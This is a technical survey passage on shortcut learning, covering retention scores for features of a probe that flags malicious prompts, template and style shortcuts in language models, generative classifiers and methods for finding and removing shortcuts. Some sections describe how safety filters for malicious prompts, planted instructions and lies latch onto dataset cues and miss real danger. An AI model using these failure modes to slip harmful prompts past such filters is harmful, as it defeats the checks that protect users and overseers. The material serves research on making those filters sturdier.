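The same leave-one-dataset-out procedure can test individual features. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

The minimum comes from the dataset whose removal reduces the weight most. A value near 1 means the weight does not depend on any single dataset. A value near 0 means removing one dataset eliminates almost all the weight, and a negative value means removing it changes the weight's sign. Fomin ignores features whose weight is almost zero and clips the scores to between 0 and 2, so negative values become 0.

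Fomin also multiplies a feature's contribution by its retention, to produce explanations that give less prominence to shortcuts:

reweighted contribution = zⱼ × wⱼ × rⱼ

Here is an invented example with three datasets:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with all datasets | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Weight without dataset 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight without dataset 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Weight without dataset 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
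| Retention | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Strength in one prompt | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary contribution | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Reweighted contribution | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Feature A contributes more to the probe's decision, but its weight comes almost entirely from dataset 3, so reweighting puts feature B first.

Reweighting changed the list of the top 20 features for 98.1 per cent of 1,000 real prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.27, and their replacements averaged 0.99. This is almost inevitable, because reweighting multiplies a feature's score by its retention, so it isn't evidence that the new explanations are better. Fomin leaves testing the explanations on people to later work.

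The reweighted scores are also less faithful to the probe. In the example, feature A adds 3.0 to the total, so an explanation that puts it at 0.3 hides the shortcut. The reweighted list suits an analyst who wants to know whether a prompt contains signs of danger that hold across datasets. Someone checking the filter for shortcuts should look instead at the features that reweighting pushes down.

### How many features count as shortcuts

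Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28 per cent), and 22 of 50 were on Gemma (44 per cent). Three datasets that contain only malicious prompts accounted for 11 of the 14 shortcuts on Llama, including six from the password dataset.

The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it would be 14 per cent at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56 per cent at 0.7. It also depends on how many features are counted. At a cut-off of 0.5, it rises from 25 per cent of the top 20 features to 43 per cent of the top 200. No natural boundary separates shortcuts from other features, so the 28 per cent is only a rough indication.

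Fomin distinguishes two types of shortcut. Pure dataset shortcuts identify a source directly, as a feature for e-mail formatting might. Context-dependent shortcuts are active in several datasets, but whether they indicate a malicious or a benign prompt depends on which datasets are in the pool. To classify the 14 features, Fomin divided how often each was active on malicious prompts by how often it was active on benign ones. Eight had a ratio below 1.5 and counted as pure. The other six separated the classes well in the full pool but depended on one dataset to do so, and a developer who checked only the ratio would have trusted them.

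The division between pure and context-dependent shortcuts is even less stable than the total. With a dividing ratio of 1.0, three shortcuts are pure and 11 are context-dependent, while with a ratio of 2.0, 13 are pure and one is context-dependent. The ratio also does not quite match the definitions, because a feature active only in one wholly malicious dataset identifies its source perfectly but would count as context-dependent due to its very high ratio.

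Retention can also be misleadingly high or low. If two datasets share a template, the weight may survive when one is left out, because the other still contains examples of the template. This could happen in Fomin's feature analysis, which treats the two password datasets as separate, though the smaller one has only 114 prompts. Conversely, a genuine sign of danger that occurs in only one dataset will have low retention, because the score measures dependence on a single dataset whether or not that dependence is a fault.

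### Removing the shortcuts changes almost nothing

If the 14 flagged features caused the poor performance on new sources, removing them should improve it. When Fomin removed them, the average AUC over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC on individual datasets rose by up to 2.8 points or fell by up to 2.4. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the poor performance, and treats retention as a diagnostic tool.

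The likely reason is that many of the 131,072 features carry overlapping information, as "Posting" and "Host" do in the newsgroup headers, so others can make up for a few that are missing. The probe may rely on the source through many weaker features, or something else may explain most of the gap.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. The table gives the change in overall accuracy on left-out datasets, for Llama except in the last row.

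| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which penalises a network if a second classifier can identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight in training | −1.0 |
| A milder version of that weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
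| Setting the 22 flagged features on Gemma to zero | +0.7 |

The probe on Llama correctly classified 81.8 per cent of prompts from left-out datasets, so none of these changes comes close to solving the problem. Some of the tests were weak. Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, and balancing the two classes could hardly help because the original probe already did so.

Removing the dataset-identifying directions is the most informative of the seven because it lowered accuracy. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the harm did not come merely from discarding information. On individual datasets, the effect of removing the dataset-identifying directions ranged from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4. These directions apparently reduced the filter's accuracy on some sources and improved it on others.

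### How a feature can mark both the source and the danger

Even a perfect filter for malicious prompts would help identify the dataset a prompt came from, because a "malicious" label rules out the five wholly benign datasets in the pool and a "benign" label rules out the six wholly malicious ones. A method that removes all information that helps identify the dataset will therefore also remove part of the signal that distinguishes malicious prompts from benign ones.

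A feature can also be tied to one dataset for a good reason. Suppose only one dataset in a pool contains documents with planted instructions, and all of these documents are e-mails with the same kind of header. One feature responds to the header and another to an instruction in the middle of a document. Both identify the dataset, but only the second is related to the danger. Both would have low retention, because leaving out the dataset removes all the evidence for either. Removing the directions that identify datasets would also damage both.

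Reweighting the existing prompts cannot separate the e-mail header from the planted instructions, because the two always occur together. Separating them requires adding harmless e-mails with the same header, or planted instructions in other kinds of document.

Wu and Wei built datasets on this principle. Each of their minimal pairs, like a pair in a contrast set, has one malicious and one benign example that share most of their text, including any surrounding template, but differ in the part that decides the label.

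Even so, new cues appeared. For one dataset, the language model Claude wrote over 500,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, while a program tracked words that often appeared in only one request of a pair. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. "Own" had the opposite imbalance, of 14,815 pairs. Editing about half of the one-sided pairs for the most imbalanced words reduced these figures to 7,377 and 5,988. Claude had used some words more often with one label than the other, as crowdworkers did when they wrote "nobody" and "sleeping" into contradictions.

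The pairs also have the same writer, Claude, so a good test score would not show how a probe handles requests that people write, although Wu and Wei do prevent a different problem. They keep the two members of each pair together when they split this dataset into training and test sets, so a probe never trains on one half of a test pair.

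## Language models that follow sentence templates and style

Large language models can learn shortcuts from patterns such as a sentence's grammar or level of formality, despite pretraining on trillions of words. Anyone who suspects that the word "never" marks harmful requests can count how often it occurs, but these patterns don't consist of particular words, so a list of influential words will not contain them.

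### Grammatical patterns tied to a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied shortcuts based on syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in a corpus. Software finds these templates by tagging every word as a noun, a verb, an adverb and so on, then counting sequences of tags. "Where is Paris located?" and "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" both have the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle.

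A template is a possible shortcut if it is much more common in one subject area than in the corpus as a whole. If most questions with a given template are about geography, a model could learn to name a country whenever a question has that template and mentions a city. In the researchers' example, a model answers "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which keeps the template but means nothing.

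To control the link between template and subject, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts. Each fact connects two items by one of 17 relations, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. Each relation had its own deliberately vague template. In the template for countries, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights to supply the second item.

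They tested each fact in its own template and in one borrowed from another relation. They also varied the wording. Synonyms keep the template and the meaning, antonyms keep the template but change the meaning, random words with the right tags turn the sentence into nonsense, and paraphrases keep the meaning but change the template. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions of the models, first with the fact's own template and then with a borrowed one.

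| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93%; 42% | 92%; 51% | 94%; 40% |
| Synonyms | 91%; 40% | 91%; 43% | 93%; 42% |
| Antonyms | 90%; 41% | 90%; 49% | 93%; 56% |
| Random words | 24%; 25% | 22%; 27% | 13%; 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53%; 44% | 75%; 63% | 84%; 50% |

Substituting antonyms hardly affected accuracy, but using a borrowed template roughly halved it, and the largest model's accuracy fell the most. The models seldom gave the right answer to nonsense in the familiar template, so the "Paris clouded" example is not typical, and the models did not rely on the sequence of tags alone.

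The training set also made the shortcut hard to avoid. Every template indicates only that two things are related, and a person has a birthplace, an occupation and a religion, so the template may be the only clue to which one the model should supply. The experiment shows that a large pretrained model can learn to link a template with a subject, but not how often ordinary training data lead it to do so.

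Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models as their developers had released them, using templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions and answers. For each tweet in a sentiment dataset, they counted a template as familiar if the model classified the tweet correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85 per cent with familiar templates and 48 per cent with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's was 69 and 36 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 33 per cent with both.

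This procedure partly guarantees its own result. A template counts as unfamiliar only if the model has just failed with it, so the model will probably fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the cause. By the researchers' own criteria, a template shortcut should also produce high accuracy when familiar templates contain antonyms or nonsense, but OLMo-2-7B reached only 46 per cent with antonyms and 15 per cent with nonsense. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained on FlanV2.

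### Shortcuts from mixing training datasets

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by tracing a model's mistakes to its training data. After pretraining, developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on a mixture of datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. The paper shows that incidental features of a dataset can become cues for the behaviour it teaches. For instance, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

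The training data for such commercial models are private, so the researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. One of its datasets trains the model to reject false premises, and includes about 250 questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked a question in the same form. The researchers trained new models with fewer of these questions, or with added questions whose premises were true. Either change reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected over 90 per cent of the false premises.

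Layout had a similar effect. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with headings such as "Context:", but did not ask for short answers. The model's answers became 70 per cent shorter on average, often a single word without any working, and its accuracy dropped by 14 per cent. Qwen2, which had different training data, hardly changed, so the new format had not simply made the questions harder.

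Tülu 3 also sometimes answered formally worded questions with code. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85 per cent of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset. A word count could find "elucidate", but the cue the researchers identified was formal vocabulary in general.

The researchers found many of these failures with a search program called SURF. It combines descriptions of prompts, such as "the query is in Russian", and has a language model write prompts to match. A second model scores the tested model's responses for a chosen fault, and descriptions that led to high scores are more likely to be used in the next round. SURF found faults in versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from late 2025. Because it searches for failures, its results can't show how common they are in ordinary use. Rewording the prompts lowered the failure rate only slightly,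 so the failures were not just quirks of exact phrasing.

### Beer reviews, formal language and borrowed opinions

Earlier work planted such patterns deliberately. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) give the example of beer reviews in which casual language goes with high ratings and formal language with low ones, because professional reviewers tend to be more critical. A classifier trained on these reviews may classify a formal review as negative even when it praises the beer.

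They divided shortcuts into three classes:

- Occurrence: the text contains a particular word ("honestly"), any of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, or any name from a category, such as a country.
- Style: the text is formal or casual, or imitates Shakespeare or Hemingway.
- Concept: the text discusses a second subject, or expresses an opinion of it that matches the label. For instance, a review labelled for how a beer feels in the mouth may also praise its aroma.

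The language model Llama 2 rewrote the texts to create the style cues. In Yelp reviews, the probability of a cue rose in equal steps from 0 per cent for one-star reviews to 100 per cent for five-star reviews. A second test set reversed these probabilities. The table gives BERT's accuracy on both test sets.

| Reviews | Cue | Same link as in training | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | "honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% |
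| Yelp | phrases like "honestly" | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| Yelp | country or city | 65.0% | 38.1% |
| Yelp | formal or casual | 60.8% | 41.5% |
| Yelp | Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4% | 33.3% |
| Beer | aroma or appearance discussed | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Beer | opinion of the aroma | 91.2% | 69.5% |

The test reviews named countries and cities that were absent from training, so BERT had learned to recognise countries and cities as categories, not just memorised names. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama models with up to 13 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and special training methods sometimes improved robustness more than increasing model size did, but no model or method resisted every kind of cue.

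### Modelling the text instead of the label

One proposed remedy is to change what a classifier learns. A discriminative classifier, the usual kind, estimates the probability of the label given the text. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the text given each possible label, one word at a time:

log p(x | y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

Here xᵢ is the i-th word of text x, and y is a label. The classifier processes the text once for each label and chooses the label under which the text is most probable.

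*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* argues that this protects against shortcuts. A discriminative classifier learns little more from examples that a shortcut already classifies correctly, as in the complaints corpus. A generative classifier still has to predict every word, so it keeps learning other features. The paper's measurements on CivilComments, the corpus of online comments, fit this account, since the gradients from most examples quickly vanished during training in the discriminative network but not in the generative one.

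The paper reports better results for generative classifiers on all five of its main benchmarks, but four of these consist of images. On the fifth, CivilComments, a generative network scored 61.4 per cent on its worst group, against 35.7 per cent for a discriminative network with the same architecture and size. However, the generative network's overall accuracy was much lower, at 79.8 per cent against 91.4 per cent. Some of this pattern could arise because the generative network may label comments toxic more often, as its decision rule treats both labels as equally common although most comments are harmless.

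In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), of Amazon, reach the opposite result. Their most controlled experiment used artificial numerical data in which a spurious feature agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time. They trained a generative and a discriminative network of nearly equal size, and the generative one did worse on the examples where the feature and label disagreed. Two transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2, showed the same pattern on these data.

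Their text experiments are less well matched, because they compare BERT with GPT-2, which differ in architecture and pretraining. In one, they had Claude rewrite film reviews in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English, and paired slang with positive reviews. When the pairing held for 90 per cent of the training reviews and styles were random at test time, accuracy on the worst group was near zero for GPT-2, the generative model, and about 27 per cent for BERT. Both were right about 90 per cent of the time overall.

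They also ran tests on CivilComments, where they added a hybrid model that learns to predict the text and then the label, but needs to process each text only once to classify it. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst. The three sizes refer to models trained from scratch.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
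| GPT-2, generative | 0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, hybrid | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The model that scored zero on the hardest group had probably learned nothing about toxicity. Its overall accuracy of 88.6 per cent and F-score of 0.833 are what a classifier would get by calling every comment harmless. Kasa and colleagues describe the zero as a complete failure on that group, but it isn't evidence of a shortcut.

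The results for the larger models conflict with the earlier paper, which reports 61.4 per cent for a generative classifier on the same corpus. The findings on the hybrid also disagree. The earlier paper found that the same arrangement did no better than a discriminative network of the same design, while Kasa and colleagues compared theirs only with BERT. The way each team selected its models may explain part of the conflict. The earlier paper used a score that gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight, whereas Kasa and colleagues used one that weights each class by its size and so favours accuracy on harmless comments.

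In the earlier paper's simulations, neither kind of classifier was always better. The generative one did better when the genuine feature varied little within each class, and worse when it varied a lot. Text may often be the harder case for a generative classifier, since a reviewer can express disappointment in many ways, while a Shakespearean style affects most of a sentence. In the film review experiment, an ideal generative classifier would count the style once, as odds of 9 to 1. A less capable one may treat each "thee" and "doth" as separate evidence, and so give the style too much weight.

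In the best-matched comparison on text, generative classifiers therefore do better on the worst group but have much lower overall accuracy. Kasa and colleagues claim only that generative training does not guarantee protection, and their evidence supports that.

### What highlighted words leave out

Word attribution scores individual words, so it can miss a model's reliance on relations between words, such as order and overlap. Take the premise "Doctors advised presidents" and the hypothesis "Presidents advised doctors". Suppose one model outputs the number of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise (three), and another outputs the total number of words in the pair (six). Deleting any one word lowers either output by one, so all six words get a deletion score of 1 in both models, although one relies on overlap and the other on length. Changing the hypothesis to "Lawyers hired plumbers"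 distinguishes the models, because the first output falls to zero and the second remains six.

In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) found a similar limit in a real model. They trained RoBERTa on only 16 MNLI examples per label, with the task worded as a sentence for the model to complete. On HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, the model scored 98.7 per cent where the overlap cues gave the right answer and 7.4 per cent where they did not. With so few training examples, the preference for overlap probably came largely from pretraining.

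They then compared two pairs with the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president". The premise was "The president was advised by the doctor" in one pair and "The president advised the doctor" in the other. RoBERTa predicted entailment for both, and maps of its attention to each word barely differed. The maps may well be accurate, since a model that ignores word order should treat the two premises alike. But a single map can't show that the model ignored word order, so two texts that differ in it have to be compared.

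A style is also hard to see because its effect is spread over many words. Suppose formality shifts a classifier's total by 3.0 in a 60-word review, while "delicious" shifts it by 0.5. If a method divides the effect of formality evenly, each word gets 0.05 for it, and "delicious" tops the list although formality has six times the influence. Deleting one word at a time may miss formality altogether, as it misses redundant header words. Category cues are similarly hard to see, because attribution may highlight a different country's name in every text. Attribution can handle such patterns if it is applied to measured properties of the text instead of individual words, as in some detectors of AI-written text, but someone has to choose those properties first.

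### Finding patterns with a grammar

A grammar can represent relations that word scores leave out. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) used a program that learns a grammar from a dataset's texts without their labels. The program then divides each text into nested phrases and ranks the phrases by mutual information, which measures how much a phrase's presence or absence reveals about the label. Mutual information is the sum of one term for each combination of label and presence or absence, and each term resembles the local mutual information that Du and colleagues calculated for single words. The program groups high-ranking phrases with the same grammatical role, so a person can inspect a few patterns instead of thousands of phrases.

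For sentence pairs, the grammar builds both sentences from one structure. It matches each word of the premise with a word of the hypothesis or with a blank, so it can represent replacements, additions and deletions. In SNLI, the program found 1,235 training pairs in which the hypothesis replaced the subject with an opposite, such as "woman" for "man", and 91.1 per cent of them were contradictions.

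Friedman and colleagues compared the grammar with integrated gradients on a pair that BERT had misclassified as entailment. In the premise, a woman pushes a coffee cart through a plaza, and in the hypothesis, a coffee worker pushes a cart. Integrated gradients highlighted five separate words, while the grammar identified the deletion of "through a plaza", a kind of change that is twice as common in entailments as in neutral pairs. When the researchers removed the phrase from the premise, BERT classified the pair correctly.

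They also used the grammar to write contrast sets. In one test, they took pairs that were not contradictions and added an opposite adjective to a different noun. For example, they paired a premise about two black dogs with a hypothesis about dogs playing with a white ball. BERT wrongly predicted contradiction for at least one edited version in 71.1 per cent of the sets. A set could contain several edited versions, so the error rate for individual edits is lower.

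The method is slow on long texts. Its running time grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both sentences makes it 64 times slower. The researchers had to exclude about a fifth of SNLI for this reason. The shared structure also works less well when the premise and hypothesis have quite different grammar.

### Separating two features that always occur together

If someone already suspects two features, a separated-feature test can show which one a classifier follows. Training uses only two of the four possible combinations, and testing uses the other two:

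| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, label X | test |
| English | test | training, label Y |

In the training data, language and content predict the label equally well. If the classifier then labels Spanish prose X and English code Y, it has learned to recognise the language.

Researchers who ran this test in 2026 on the small language model Qwen3-1.7B found that it did follow the language. They tested 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, including capital letters, formality, sycophancy and lying. Claude wrote most of the passages, and both classes covered the same topics. The researchers measured the outcome in three ways:

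- They trained all the model's weights to answer X or Y after each passage.
- They trained a linear probe on the model's activations, averaged over the passage.
- They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

For features A and B, they computed a margin, the average log-odds in favour of the label that A implies over the label that B implies. A single strength for each feature predicted the margins well, much as chess ratings predict results:

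margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

When the researchers left a pair out of the calculation, the strengths still predicted which feature would win in 92.4 per cent of cases for full training and 96.5 per cent for probes.

The language of the text and spelling with digits in place of letters were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, though harmfulness competed better with other features in a model with 27 billion weights. In one case, a model that had learned to separate emotional falsehoods from unemotional truths was given an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false. It assigned a 99.6 per cent probability that the passage belonged with the truths. A filter for lies trained on such data would miss that passage.

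Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fully trained model towards that feature but barely affected the averaged probe. Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the intended feature, corrected predictions on the other in 69 per cent of cases. Adding these examples tended to fail when the shortcut was much stronger.

The features' strengths are not fixed. A model trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but when the researchers swapped the moods, it learned confidence. AI tools ran most of the experiments. The researcher in charge thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but put the chance that the overall account was right at about 80 per cent.

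### Averaging over changes of wording

Rewording can also correct a prediction without retraining the model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to edit a text so that the shortcut feature varies, then average the classifier's predictions. If a classifier gives a beer review a 90 per cent chance of being positive in casual language and 50 per cent in formal language, the equally weighted average is 70 per cent, whichever version the reviewer wrote.

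Matton and colleagues prove that the best predictor unaffected by the shortcut is a weighted average of this kind. Equal weights are not always best, because the right weights depend on the training data, and they generally cannot be worked out from the trained model and unlabelled texts alone. The researchers therefore developed a procedure that uses tests to choose among several ways of averaging. It did better than other corrections that leave the model unchanged, and came close to models fine-tuned on data without the correlation. It needs no access to the model's parameters, but someone has to identify the shortcut before the second model can edit it.
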